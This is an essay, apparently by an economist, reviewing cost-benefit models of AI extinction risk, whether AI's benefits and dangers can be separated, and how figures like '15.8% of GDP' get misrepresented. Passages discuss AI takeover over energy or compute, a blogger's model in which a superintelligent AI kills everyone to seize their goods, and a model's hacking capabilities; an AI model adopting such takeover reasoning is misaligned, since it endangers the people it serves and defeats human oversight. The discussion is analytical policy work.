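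The post had been public for well over a year by then. Its conclusion that a pause was rarely worthwhile came partly from a programming mistake, which no reader could have spotted by examining the assumptions. Houlden left the old table below the note, so anyone who copies the table without reading the note will repeat the error.

### When waiting teaches nothing

The case for delay fails if people learn nothing while they wait. In the example with an average risk of 6%, a planner who waits a year and learns nothing loses about 0.17% of baseline welfare. Houlden warns that a pause is unlikely to make AI safer unless people also invest in safety. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) likewise observes that extra time is valuable only if safety research is productive, which nobody has measured. There may also be too little time to learn if rivals do not wait.

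Some safety research may be impossible without more capable systems. Researchers can't use a far less intelligent system to test whether a method would control a superintelligence, and what they learn from today's AI may not apply to its successors. If so, researchers would learn less and less during a long pause at today's level. This favours moving forward in steps rather than at full speed, so that researchers have time to study each new system before the next arrives.

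The most serious difficulty is that the first warning may be the catastrophe itself. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, society grows more confident as time passes without a disaster, because a disaster, if one were coming, would probably have appeared by then. That inference is much weaker when the disaster is extinction. Suppose a planner thinks the annual risk of extinction from using AI is equally likely to be 1% or 2%. Jones's planner with log utility changes its decision between these two values. Ten years of safe use would raise the probability of the lower risk only from 50% to 52.5%, and humanity would have taken a 14% chance of extinction to learn that.

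This difficulty weakens the case for learning from use, because a safe record provides so little evidence about the danger. It also weakens the case for waiting if only use would reveal the danger. Delay has option value only if people can safely observe informative signs of danger, such as deceptive behaviour in tests or failures in less powerful systems.

The debate over the 2023 pause letter shows how easy it is to misjudge such evidence. According to Business & Finance, more than 1,000 researchers and executives, including Acemoglu, called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, but no discernible pause followed. Koh and Sanguanmoo, writing in June 2026, think the call now looks premature, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and developing them had taught people a lot about their benefits and dangers.

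The second reason is better than the first. Even if continuing had carried an 11% risk of catastrophe, there would have been an 89% chance of reaching 2026 safely, so a good outcome is only weak evidence that the risk was small. But if researchers learned things from the more powerful systems that they could not have learned from GPT-4, a pause would have delayed that knowledge. However, six months is a short delay, and the letter asked laboratories to spend it developing shared safety protocols.

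These alternatives to a single decision are all still cost-benefit models, and each needs an assumption about learning or safety research that Jones's cutoff does not. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, a coming disaster becomes apparent at a rate of 5% a year. Gans assumes that full adoption reveals any harm within one period, and Houlden assumes that a year's pause lowers the hazard by 10% or 20%. None of them estimated these figures from data on AI.

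## Do AI's benefits and its catastrophic risks have to be accepted together?

Jones's first model and the one-time gamble both assume that AI's benefits and dangers can't be separated. In the first model, the planner chooses only how many years to run the AI. Each year adds 10% to consumption and a 1% chance of extinction, so more growth always means more risk. In the one-time gamble, society takes all of AI or none of it.

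Jones says in his introduction that AI's benefits and risks are correlated, because an AI powerful enough to transform living standards is also more likely to be powerful enough to end humanity. This is plausible, but the correlation concerns how powerful AI might turn out to be, and it doesn't show that people have to accept the risks to get the benefits. The same physics makes both nuclear power and nuclear bombs possible, yet most countries with nuclear power stations have no bombs.

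Splitting the bundle can change the planner's decision even if the totals stay the same. Suppose specialised tools supply 6 of the 10 percentage points of growth and a hazard of 0.1% a year, while autonomous general systems supply the other 4 points and a hazard of 0.9%. The planner would accept the bundle, because 10% growth exceeds the expected loss of 6%. A planner who could choose separately would accept the tools, which offer a gain of 6% against an expected loss of 0.6%, but reject the general systems, which offer a gain of 4% against an expected loss of 5.4%.

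At γ = 2, a planner who has to take the bundle stops after 4.5 years with consumption up 57%. A planner who can run the tools alone continues for 36 years and reaches almost nine times today's consumption, at a slightly lower total risk. The split is invented, but it shows how much consumption a planner can lose by assuming that the benefits and risks have to be accepted together.

Jones has treated the direction of technology as a choice before. In a 2016 paper, he argued that as people get richer, it may be best to slow growth or at least redirect innovation towards technologies that save lives.

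### Building tools instead

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2023, revised March 2025) proposes building AI tools but not autonomous general systems. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced technology, sorts AI systems by their autonomy, generality and capability. An auction-bidding bot is autonomous but neither general nor especially capable. AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at Go, is extremely capable but plays only one game. Aguirre would allow systems with one of these properties, manage those with two much more carefully, and prohibit those that combine all three at a high level.

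*Engineering the future*, a chapter on the website of the essay Keep The Future Human, adds that any tool that acts on its own should come with guaranteed limits. A guarantee here means a number for the probability of failure and a reason to believe it. This probability would be easier to estimate than the risk of extinction, because a narrow tool that people use thousands of times builds up a record of failures.

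Aguirre thinks people would lose surprisingly little. He argues that existing biologists and chemists could achieve far more in medicine with better tools. He concedes that cures would take longer and calls this "a real cost". But if some large benefit does require general AI, people can still have it later, once someone has shown how to build it safely.

Jones's examples give this view some support. He mentions protein folding, drug discovery and evaluating images to show that AI might lower death rates, and specialised systems can help with all three. But predicting a protein's shape is only one step towards a treatment, and the examples do not show that specialised systems could halve the death rate, as the AI in his model does.

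An essay from the Social Market Foundation, a British think tank, casts more doubt on the economic gains. It suggests that weaker narrow AI may not bring the growth that the UK Treasury expects. Stronger narrow AI might, but the distinction between it and general AI could be hard to maintain.

Tools can also do harm, and Aguirre compares them to chainsaws rather than pet tigers. He expects them to displace many workers, and wants strict limits on the public release of powerful models because users can remove their safeguards. He also doubts that refusing dangerous requests would make general systems acceptable. In Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, he points out that refusals would do nothing about unemployment or concentrated power, which result from uses that companies permit and profit from.

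### Comparing general AI with the best alternative

If tools can deliver some of AI's benefits, a planner should compare general AI with a future that has those tools. Jones's first model instead compares it with an economy that does not grow. Houlden corrected this by adding 2% growth without AI and letting the risk arrive over time.

This cuts AI use from 37 years to 15 and the accumulated chance of extinction from 31% to 14%, assuming near-log utility, 10% growth with AI and a 1% hazard. At γ = 2 and γ = 3, Jones's planner would use AI for a few years, but Houlden's would never use it. In Houlden's model, AI adds only 8 percentage points of growth instead of 10, and extinction would destroy a future that was getting richer even without AI.

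Houlden calls the overall effect "pretty modest", because ordinary growth matters less when AI brings very fast growth. If AI raised growth to 30%, then with near-log utility and a 5% discount rate, the best period would fall only from 68 years to 62.

Tools could make the effect larger by raising growth without general AI. With the same discount rate and an AI that brings 10% growth, even a planner with near-log utility would never switch the AI on if the economy could grow by more than about 3.3% a year without it.

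The same correction applies to Jones's one-time gamble. If τ is the one-time extinction risk from the tools and U_tools is total welfare with them if humanity survives, the cutoff for general AI becomes

δ* = 1 − (1 − τ) × U_tools/U_AI

The table sets γ = 2 and assumes that general AI brings 10% growth and immediately halves the death rate. It also assumes that the tools carry no extinction risk.

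| What people would have without general AI | Risk cutoff for general AI |
|---|---|
| 2% growth and today's death rate (Jones's comparison) | 29% |
| 4% growth and today's death rate | 27% |
| 2% growth, with the death rate halved after 20 years | 12% |
| 2% growth, with the death rate halved after 10 years | 8.7% |
| 2% growth, with the death rate halved at once | 4.3% |

Tools that doubled economic growth would hardly change the cutoff. Matching general AI's medical benefits would lower it from 29% to 4.3%, or to 5.3% if the tools carried a 1% extinction risk of their own. Jones's most favourable results for AI therefore depend on assuming that only the dangerous kind of AI can extend people's lives.

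The planner's choice also depends on the delay that Aguirre concedes. At a 10% risk, the planner would choose general AI if tools took 20 years to halve the death rate, but would refuse it if they took 10.

### Choosing what comes first

Tools might also make general AI safer if they came first. Bostrom proposed differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) describes a version in which society might delay advanced AI, nanotechnology and synthetic biology while investing in AI safety and biosecurity. The paper acknowledges that this would be hard to coordinate. It also argues against delaying superintelligence for centuries, because another dangerous technology, such as self-replicating nanotechnology, might arrive in the meantime.

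Slowing science in general could increase the risk from hostile groups. In the model in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), large organisations have the newest capabilities, while small groups, some of them hostile, get access to them later. Faster science widens the gap. If small groups are 20 years behind and capabilities are equally useful for defence and attack, defenders have about 1.5 times as many capabilities as attackers when capabilities grow by 2% a year, and 2.2 times as many when they grow by 4%.

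AI could remove the defenders' advantage by making new capabilities available to everyone. At 4% growth, an AI that gave small groups half of the capabilities they lacked would reduce the advantage from 2.2 times to 1.4 times. If it gave them all of those capabilities, the advantage would disappear however fast science advanced. The model therefore supports rapid progress combined with limits on who can use the most dangerous capabilities.

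*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is pessimistic about relying on protective technology, because defences would have to work in every relevant domain. A society with excellent vaccines and poor computer security would still be vulnerable to cyberattacks.

Governments can also control where people use AI. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a planner allows AI in some sectors before others. They find that a rule treating all sectors alike helps but is generally not enough to produce the best outcome. Controls by sector work better against disinformation and bad medical advice than against extinction, because an AI capable of taking over might be able to do so from any sector.

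### Are safety and speed separate choices?

In Jones's papers, the planner decides how much to use AI and how much to spend on safety. Lashkari questions whether these decisions are separate, noting that most of the safety proposals in a 2024 paper by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues would also affect AI development.

A rule that required lengthy testing, for example, might cost little money but slow the growth that AI brings. Jones's spending model leaves out this slowdown. Suppose a measure is free but lowers growth with AI from 10% to 8% a year, and AI carries a 5% extinction risk. At γ = 2, the measure is worthwhile if it reduces the risk by about half a percentage point. Near log utility, it would not be worthwhile even if it eliminated the risk.

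Safety work can also encourage people to use more AI. Under log utility, Jones's first planner refuses AI at a 2% annual hazard and so faces no extinction risk from it. If safety research halved the hazard to 1%, the same planner would run the AI for 40 years and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. The research would raise expected welfare but also make extinction more likely. Anyone who funds safety work to prevent extinction therefore has to consider how much extra AI use it will lead to.

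### Can developers remove the danger and keep the rest?

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, is strong evidence that some benefits and dangers come from the same improvements. Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to find and exploit security flaws, and attributes these skills to general improvements in areas such as coding and reasoning. In one test, Anthropic ran its models on about 7,000 entry points in open-source software and graded the worst crashes they could cause on a scale from 1 to 5. An earlier model, Opus 4.6, reached level 3 once. Mythos Preview reached level 5, full control over what the program does next, on ten fully patched targets.

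The same skill helps defenders, who have to find a flaw before they can fix it. Just Security, an online journal, quotes Anthropic's claim that Mythos had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

Anthropic initially withheld its entire Mythos model from the public. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reports that the company was waiting for safeguards on the most dangerous capabilities, so the public also had to wait for the model's other skills. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic gave several large companies and more than 40 other organisations access so they could repair their software before similar models became widely available.

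This is a form of differential development in which defenders get a capability before attackers do. It works only if defenders use the head start well. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* warns that defenders may be unable to repair flaws as quickly as AI finds them, and cites an estimate that Chinese models are seven months behind American ones.

Anthropic planned to block the most dangerous uses in future general releases. *Section 3*, an online summary of its safety report on Mythos, describes "high risk dual use" requests, such as developing exploits, which have some harmless purposes. Anthropic intended to block most such requests, so security testers who write exploits to check their clients' defences would lose a legitimate use of the model.

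Some sceptics think Anthropic exaggerated the danger. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation, they argue that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and did not lead to a catastrophe when it launched. This argument is a reason to doubt predictions of immediate disaster, but it does not show that developers can separate the ability to repair software from the ability to attack it.

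Biology provides better evidence that AI's benefits can be separated from its catastrophic risks. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes removing text about potentially dangerous biology from a language model's training data. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, and the study found no harm to unrelated abilities. In a statement from the University of Oxford (2025), co-author Stephen Casper says that the model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even after further training. This matters most for openly available models, because developers cannot recall them after release.

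However, the result concerns unrelated abilities. A model that knows little about dangerous pathogens may still write good software, but it might be less useful for designing vaccines against them. The method is also harder to apply to hacking, because removing everything useful to a hacker would also remove much of what a programmer needs.

The danger of an AI takeover would be harder still to filter out. Growiec and Prettner point out that an AI could take over without being conscious or hostile, if its goals conflicted with human ones, for instance over the use of energy or computing power. The abilities that would make such a conflict dangerous, such as planning and acting without supervision, would also allow a general system to do people's work for them.

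### What would show how separable they are?

Since longer lives have the largest effect on the cutoff, the most useful evidence would show how much faster general systems can improve medicine than specialised tools can. Researchers could give two similar teams the same medical problems and budgets, with one team using specialised tools and the other supervising a general system that planned and ran most of the research. If both teams took about ten years because clinical trials take that long, there would be little reason to accept a higher extinction risk for the general system. If the team with the general system did in two years what took the other team twenty, the bundling assumption would look much more reasonable for medicine.

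For misuse, developers could train pairs of models that differ only in whether their training data includes dangerous material, then compare them on closely related work, such as vaccine design. They could also publish how many legitimate requests their safeguards block. If the models performed similarly and the safeguards blocked few legitimate requests, that would suggest that developers can make models safer without reducing their usefulness much.

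It is harder to test whether AI systems built as tools would stay that way. Aguirre wants people to stay closely involved in important decisions, but competition gives companies a reason to hand those decisions to AI. AI companies could record how often customers turn off the steps that require human approval, and whether they do so more as systems become more reliable. If most customers turn them off, keeping AI as a tool would probably require legal limits on its autonomy, and countries that kept those limits would have to compete with countries that did not.

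## Do the models' numbers carry more authority than they deserve?

Jones has been open about how little support his inputs have. He called the hazards in *The A.I. Dilemma* "completely made up", and SIEPR reports his warning that none of that paper's results are predictions or prescriptions. When Gilson (2026) interviewed him for Stanford's business school about spending on AI safety, he said "I can't tell you exactly what the right number is". Yet his papers contain figures like 15.8% of GDP, which other people repeat.

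Critics make two complaints about such figures. One is false precision, where a figure is more exact than its inputs justify, like a forecast of 17.43 degrees for a day next month. The other is rhetorical authority, where people believe a figure because it came from a model. "At least 1% of GDP" is not precise, but it may persuade people who would ignore the same opinion from someone without a model.

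### How precise is 15.8%?

Jones's baseline estimate, that the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP, depends on guesses about the size of the risk, how much of it spending could remove, and how much spending a year's GDP would achieve. Jones reports that doubling the risk raises the best level to 23.2%. In his formula, doubling both the risk and the share that spending could remove raises it to 30%, while halving both lowers it to 0.6%. Nobody has the evidence to rule out any of these combinations, so there is no basis for stating the estimate to a decimal place.

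Jones ran the model 10 million times, so the average of 8.1% is accurate to about a hundredth of a percentage point, but only for the ranges he chose. When he raises the maximum risk from 2% to 10%, the average becomes 20.7%. His original range also gives little weight to optimistic estimates. The median superforecaster put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, which is about 0.05% a decade if spread evenly, and only about one run in 40 uses a risk that low.

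In Jones's paper, the short spending formula uses 0.01 for effectiveness and 1% for risk. In slides from July 2025, Jones replaced these with 0.1 and 0.1%. Each guess had moved by a factor of ten, but in opposite directions, so the answer was still 1.8% of GDP. In August, Jones went back to the original values. Both sets of slides describe the inputs as "the smallest numbers". The formula would give 0.18% of GDP with the smaller value of each guess and about 15% with the larger.

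Jones ended the July talk by asking how large the risk is and what evidence there is that spending reduces it, having just changed his guesses about both.

### From the paper to the public

Between the 26 January and 17 March 2025 versions of his paper, Jones kept his figures of 15.8% for the baseline and 8.1% for the average but made his wording more cautious. In January he called it "likely optimal" to spend at least 1.8% of GDP, and in March he wrote that it "could be optimal". He also changed his claim that a selfish perspective "implies that we should be spending significant amounts" to "suggests that we might". In both versions, however, he writes that it "is optimal" to spend more than 5% of GDP in all the variations he tries one at a time.

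Four later accounts show what happened to the figures outside the paper. One is in Klement on Investing, a newsletter for investors. Another is a forum post by Impatient_Longtermist (2025), *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, which summarised the paper. "OOMs" are orders of magnitude, so the title means that spending is over a thousand times too low. The other two are Gilson's article and Andrew Leigh's Australian Treasury lecture.

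| Account | Share of GDP | Is the risk described as uncertain? | Does it mention that a third of runs give zero? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones, March 2025 | 15.8% baseline, 8.1% average | Yes | Yes |
| Klement on Investing | 15.3% baseline | Yes | No |
| Impatient_Longtermist | 1% to 8% | Only through an "if" | No |
| Gilson | At least 1%, average just over 8% | Yes | Yes |
| Australian Treasury lecture | 1% in some calibrations, above 8% at baseline | Yes, in general terms | Not where Leigh discusses Jones |

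Accounts of Jones's results mostly kept the uncertainty about the risk, but they often left out that, even within his own ranges, the best amount to spend was sometimes zero. Without those cases, readers can accept that the risk is uncertain and still wrongly assume that any sensible estimate would justify spending a lot.

The newsletter's 15.3% is probably a slip, since its other percentages match the paper. A more serious problem is that it gives the impression the money would halve the risk. In the model, only unlimited spending would halve the risk, and the recommended amount would remove about a third of it. The newsletter opens with a warning that the post is "a thought experiment, not empirical research", but near the end its author concludes that the lack of spending "shows that as a society, we are carelessly living in the moment", which a thought experiment can't show unless its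 assumptions are true.

Impatient_Longtermist converts 1% to 8% of GDP into $290 billion to $1.5 trillion a year, but if 1% is $290 billion, 8% is $2.3 trillion. Impatient_Longtermist then divides the dollar amounts by an estimate of worldwide safety spending in 2024, just over $100 million, and concludes that the United States should spend 3,000 to 15,000 times more. This multiple adds a guess about what counts as safety spending to Jones's guesses. Jones listed current spending as an open question in his July slides.

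Gilson gives the most careful of the four accounts, reporting both the average and the runs in which optimal spending was zero. But the article's main claim is that optimal spending "should be at least 1%" of GDP, which sounds like a minimum. In the paper, optimal spending reached that level in 65.1% of runs. Quality Digest, a trade magazine that reprinted the article, kept the warning that nobody can give an exact figure.

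Jones uses "baseline" both for his main set of parameter values, which gives 15.8%, and as the heading for a column of simulation results that average 8.1%. His conclusion describes the main parameter values but gives the answer as "more than 8%". Leigh repeated this ambiguity by saying that Jones's "baseline selfish calibration" gives a figure above 8%.

Jones asks for much less in his talks. In his August 2025 slides, he concludes that spending a third of 1% of GDP, or $100 billion a year, is straightforward to justify. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, calls the same amount "easy to justify", and he repeated this at a Stanford reunion in May. The newsletter's slip of half a percentage point amounts to about $155 billion a year, more than the total he now recommends.

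The August slides lower the recommendation from 1% of GDP to a third of 1%, but they report the same simulations as the paper. Fewer than 2% of runs fall between zero and 1% of GDP, so the lower recommendation holds in hardly any more cases. Jones seems to have chosen an amount that he expects people to find reasonable. That is sensible in a talk, but it means the recommendation rests more on his judgment than on the model.

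### The same argument about climate models

Economists have had a version of this dispute over climate change. Integrated assessment models combine simple models of the climate and the economy. Governments have used them to estimate the social cost of carbon, the damage in dollars from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide.

In *Climate Change Policy: What Do the Models Tell Us?* (2013), the economist Robert Pindyck called these models "close to useless" for policy. He argued that modellers choose the discount rate arbitrarily, although it has a huge effect on the results, and that they have no good evidence for their equations linking temperature to economic damage. He also thought the models reveal nothing about the possibility of a climate catastrophe, which matters most. In his view, they create an illusion of knowledge and precision. The US government's 2010 estimates show how much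 the discount rate affects the results. The central figure was $21 a tonne at a rate of 3%, but the same models gave $5 at 5% and $35 at 2.5%.

Some modellers proposed handling unknown parameters by drawing them at random from a range, as Jones does. Pindyck replied in *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy* (2017) that this doesn't help if nobody knows the right range. His objection is a good reason not to treat Jones's 8.1% as an estimate of what society should spend, but the exercise is still useful because the runs show which combinations of guesses lead to no spending at all.

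Defenders of the climate models gave two main answers. John Weyant argued in 2017 that the models have been useful for understanding how parts of the problem fit together, even where their forecasts are poor. In the same year, Gilbert Metcalf and James Stock defended the continued use of the social cost of carbon in regulation and called for better models and clearer documentation. An agency weighing a rule's costs and benefits can't avoid putting a value on emissions, because leaving them out sets the value at zero. A US appeals court made this point in 2008 when it faulted regulators for giving no value to the carbon savings from fuel-economy standards. The court accepted that estimates varied but held that the value was "certainly not zero".

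Weyant's answer is a better defence of Jones's models than the argument from regulation, because no agency yet needs a figure for AI extinction risk to complete a rule. AI modellers also have weaker evidence than climate modellers, who can test the physical part of their models against temperature records. But Jones's models are much easier to inspect. Pindyck objected partly that arbitrary choices are hard to see in complicated models, whereas a reader with a calculator can find the choices that produce Jones's 15.8%.

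Pindyck did not object to every calculation about catastrophes. Jones cites two papers by Pindyck and Ian Martin as precursors, including in their use of the value of a statistical life to measure the gains from avoiding disasters.

### Why officials want a number

Disclaimers may not help much if the people using a figure have reasons to ignore them. In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argued that officials rely on strict quantitative rules mainly when others distrust their judgment. He described quantification as "a way of making decisions without seeming to decide". In his best-known example, the US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and flood defences, made its cost-benefit analysis increasingly formal because railways, power companies and rival agencies kept challenging its projects. French state engineers had more prestige and could rely more on their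 own discretion.

On this account, the more exposed officials are to criticism, the more they want a number, and they may want one even if it is weak. A minister who wanted to spend billions on AI safety would face critics who thought the danger was imaginary, and could defend "The model recommends 8%" more easily than "I am worried". But Porter's history also shows why outsiders might welcome the number. They can challenge it, and an official who relies on a published method can't easily abandon it when the result is inconvenient.

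Andrea Saltelli and 21 co-authors, including Porter, proposed rules for responsible modelling in *Five ways to ensure that models serve society* (2020), which they published during the Covid-19 pandemic. They want modellers to:

- vary all the uncertain assumptions together and show how the results change;
- avoid making a model more complex than the evidence can support;
- be open about the interests and values that shape how they frame the problem;
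- consider the harm a number might do once people start using it;
- admit what nobody knows.

Jones does well on complexity and admitting ignorance. He varies five inputs together, but keeps the curvature of utility at 2 and never changes the form of the equation linking spending to risk. His paper does worst on how people will use the results, since a percentage of GDP is easy to repeat without its conditions.

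He could have included the condition in the result. With his other baseline values, the optimal spending in the model is zero if the ten-year risk is below about 0.24%, and at least 1% of GDP if it is above about 0.26%. The headline could then have been that we should spend at least 1% of GDP a year if we think the risk over the next decade is above about 0.25%, and if spending a year's GDP would remove a quarter of that risk. This is clumsier than "at least 1% of GDP", but anyone who repeated it would also repeat that it depends on two quantities nobody knows, the size of the risk and how much of it spending would remove.

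### Is this laundering?

Narayanan and Kapoor subtitled their essay "How speculation gets laundered through pseudo-quantification". They argue that people tend to trust a risk more when it is stated as a number than in words, because the probabilities they usually see come from a sound method, such as an insurer's accident records. An expert can turn a vague fear into a precise-looking probability, which a policymaker then turns back into a vague feeling. They mention Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who called herself a techno-optimist because she put the probability of doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve that label for someone whose estimate was about a thousand times lower.

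The word "laundering" is unfair to Jones, because laundering conceals where money came from and he openly calls a hazard "completely made up". Narayanan and Kapoor ask forecasters to explain the process and evidence behind a number, and Jones largely does. The two don't object to forecasting as an academic activity, and they hold policymakers responsible for avoiding its misuse.

The word fits the forum post better. Impatient_Longtermist values mainstream economics as a means of "legitimation", and repeats a remark attributed to the economist Tyler Cowen that he would start listening when a top economics journal published work "showing the risk is real". Jones's paper can't show that, because he assumes the risk. A reader who sees a Stanford economist's name beside a figure in the trillions could easily conclude that economics had confirmed the danger. Readers can make this mistake even when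 nobody hides anything, because they can lose track of which numbers went into the model and which came out.

Jones's estimate can seem more authoritative than it is because it multiplies a well-supported number by a guess. Decades of research support the $10 million value of a statistical life, but the 1% risk has no comparable support. Their product, $100,000 per person, looks like an official valuation but is only as reliable as the guess. Jones also calls his range of 0 to 2% "relatively conservative", and it is lower than the median estimates of 5% or 10% in the survey of AI researchers he cites. But Narayanan and Kapoor think policymakers should ignore surveys of that kind, so the lower range would not reassure a sceptic.

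### Forecasts without numbers

Verbal claims can also carry more authority than they deserve. SIEPR quotes Sam Altman telling a conference in 2015 that AI would "most likely, sort of lead to the end of the world", and that there would be great companies in the meantime. Many people will take such a statement seriously because of who made it, even though it contains no assumptions that anyone could test or change.

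Jones's work uses both analogy and numbers, which lets readers compare the two styles. He often asks how people would react to an alien spaceship approaching Earth. The ship is near Saturn in his March 2025 paper, near Jupiter in the July slides and near Pluto from August onward. The analogy is equally vivid in every version, and readers can't tell whether the changes make AI more or less dangerous. When he changed his numerical guesses in July, however, anyone could calculate what difference each change made.

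The newsletter's wrong percentage and the forum post's faulty conversion are also easy to find because the paper and the arithmetic are public, but this helps only if people check. One commenter on the forum post objected that charities in poor countries can save a life for about $5,000, but did not mention the conversion. A number like "8% of GDP" can also spread more easily than the argument behind it, because the reasons for doubting it take more than a sentence to explain.

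### Has anyone acted on the numbers?

No government or company is known to have based a decision about AI on one of these models. Leigh's lecture is the closest Jones's figures have come to government, but Leigh says he does not aim to advocate a single policy. Chevalier observed in September 2025 that the US Congress and president were maintaining spending on asteroid defence in the 2026 budgets while cutting spending on AI risk. Jones had been recommending the opposite since January.

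Climate models have had much more practical influence than cost-benefit models of AI risk, because US agencies used the social cost of carbon in regulations. The fear that the AI risk models will mislead officials is still a prediction. So far, the evidence that Jones's figures carry too much authority comes from people arguing about AI rather than people setting budgets.

If a government adopted a figure from one of these models, the public would find it hard to challenge. Chevalier asks how people could judge whether policymakers were spending enough when the probability of disaster is subjective and uncertain. A government that spent 1% of GDP and one that spent nothing could each cite runs of Jones's model in which its choice was optimal.

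## What is the case for building formal models anyway?

Defenders of formal models concede much of this criticism. In the Australian Treasury lecture, Andrew Leigh accepts that nobody can give well-founded probabilities for catastrophic risks, which makes expected values harder to use. He still argues that abandoning cost-benefit analysis would deprive people of "a disciplined way to reckon with the scale of the loss". Lashkari asked whether AI risk was more speculative than a pandemic, and whether it was less clear what investing in safety would involve. But in his slides on Jones's spending paper, he praises its "transparent assumptions" and ends by urging economists not to abandon important problems for lack of data.

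"Disciplined" could mean that building a model forces people to state their assumptions, reveals contradictions between those assumptions, shows which inputs matter most, or produces results nobody had guessed. There are now enough models of AI risk to test each of these claims.

### Posner on catastrophes

Richard Posner, an American judge and legal scholar, made a similar case in his 2004 book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response*. He applied cost-benefit analysis to asteroids, particle accelerators, climate change and bioterrorism, but set aside superintelligent machines because he thought they would take decades of scientific progress to become a threat. In *The Big One*, a review of the book, Parson (2007) reports Posner's claim that the method is useful even when the estimates are "only wide bounds or slightly informed speculation".

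The method works well for disasters that recur. Posner (2006), in *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk*, points out that we should compare the yearly cost of tsunami protection with the yearly expected loss, not the total. On that test he favours better emergency response but doubts that moving people away from most coasts would be worth the cost. Posner (2008), in *Public policy towards catastrophe*, notes that engineers put the chance of the New Orleans flood at 0.33% a year, which sounds negligible but comes to almost 10% over thirty years. People can confuse yearly and cumulative risk just as easily when discussing AI. Equations help only if they distinguish different kinds of risk, which Jones's δ does not.

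Particle accelerators are a harder test. Some physicists considered whether a collision could create a form of matter that would convert the whole Earth into more of itself. Most experts thought this extremely unlikely. According to Parson, one laboratory put the upper limit on the risk at 1 in 500,000 a year, but other assumptions gave 1 in 50,000 or 1 in 500 billion. With 6 billion people alive at the time, those limits range from 120,000 expected deaths a year to about one every 80 years. Multiplying by the population makes the stakes vivid but doesn't narrow the range, and bounds this wide help only if they all fall on the same side of the break-even point.

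Posner knew that the usual cost-benefit method needed changes for catastrophes, and Resources for the Future's *Environmental Catastrophe and Cost-Benefit Analysis* announced a lecture in which he would explain them. Parson was persuaded that all four risks deserved more attention, but thought Posner's conclusions came from separate arguments about each risk. He found the general framework thin and thought Posner applied it unevenly.

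Healy (2005), in *Posner forgets himself again*, describes Posner apparently abandoning the method. In an online discussion, a reader said that cars were probably more likely to kill him than terrorists were, and asked whether the government should therefore ban cars. By Healy's account, Posner had become convinced that probabilities were no use for that kind of uncertainty. Healy is an unsympathetic source, but the episode shows a limit of the defence. A method disciplines people only if they stick to it when they dislike the answer. Jones faced a milder form of this temptation when he rejected low values of γ partly because of the risks they would justify.

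### Cowen asks for a model

In *Economics Rules* (2015), the economist Dani Rodrik makes a more modest case for models. He compares them to laboratory experiments, which isolate one cause by keeping others out. A model can therefore be useful even though it leaves out most of the world, as long as its critical assumptions are realistic enough. An assumption is critical if replacing it with a more realistic one would substantially change the conclusion. Rodrik thinks economists make progress largely by adding models to a collection, and that their skill lies in choosing the right one for a particular situation.

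This fits Jones's stated aim in *The A.I. Dilemma* to "elucidate the economic forces" rather than give an exact answer. It also suggests that criticism of his single-planner assumption is serious. That assumption is critical, because adding a rival can turn a gain in expected welfare into a loss.

Tyler Cowen wanted models for a different reason, which was to let others see and discuss the assumptions. On the economist Russ Roberts's podcast in May 2023, he complained that people had been warning about AI and extinction for about 20 years without producing a single model. "Show us your models", he said. He thought the long essays they wrote instead mostly piled up arguments and made readers anxious. *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (Cowen, 2023) summarizes the episode and adds that worriers are too willing to give the state more power to reduce an uncertain risk.

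Jones presented both of his adoption models at Markus' Academy on 26 May. Cowen had asked for a different kind of model, one of how the world is supposed to end, and compared this with models of Covid-19 and climate change that researchers test against data. Jones takes the probability of extinction as given and calculates whether the benefits would justify the risk, so even a perfect version of his model would give Cowen no new reason to believe in the danger.

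In one reply to Cowen, someone ten million years ago tries to model the threat that the descendants of chimpanzees would pose to the descendants of ground sloths. The two animals lived on different continents, a sloth could win a fight with a chimpanzee, and no trend would have pointed to weapons. This is a good argument against requiring data before taking a new danger seriously, but a weaker one against writing down assumptions, since people could have discussed the assumption that the chimpanzees' descendants might invent weapons.

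### A model that was supposed to add nothing

A blogger who took up Cowen's challenge started with a textbook model in which consumers own some goods and trade them at market prices. One consumer is a superintelligent AI, which can kill everyone else before trading begins and take what they own. If the AI starts with a tenth of all goods, it can trade and end up with goods worth a tenth of the total, or kill everyone else and end up with everything. The blogger sketched a proof that there is always an equilibrium in which the AI kills everyone else, and that no other equilibrium is better for the AI.

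The blogger did not regard this as a discovery. An AI given the option to kill will almost certainly use it, and people worried about AI had not bothered to write such models because, in the blogger's view, the models would all give the same answer. The model was meant to make sceptics say where they disagreed. They might doubt that AI could kill everyone, expect developers to give it safer goals, or deny that real AI systems pursue goals in this way.

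The exercise also made an assumption explicit. The blogger stated that nobody in the model produces anything, so people are worth no more to the AI than the goods they already own. A reader asked for a version that included production, because an AI might do better by letting people work. Thompson's later model of a superintelligence that taxes its subjects includes production, and a sufficiently patient AI in that model keeps people alive.

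A verbal argument that an AI would kill us for our resources also leaves out production, but the omission is easier to miss than in a formal model. Economists are used to seeing production in their models, so they notice when it is absent. This is good evidence that models expose assumptions, even though the person who built this model expected little from it.

Cowen's reaction to another of Jones's models, which treats population as the main source of economic growth, also supports the claim. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Cowen called the model "far too much a one-factor model" and argued that the world's effective population had grown a great deal while many places had become no more innovative. The model did not persuade him, but he could identify the assumption he rejected and give evidence against it.

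### Finding contradictions

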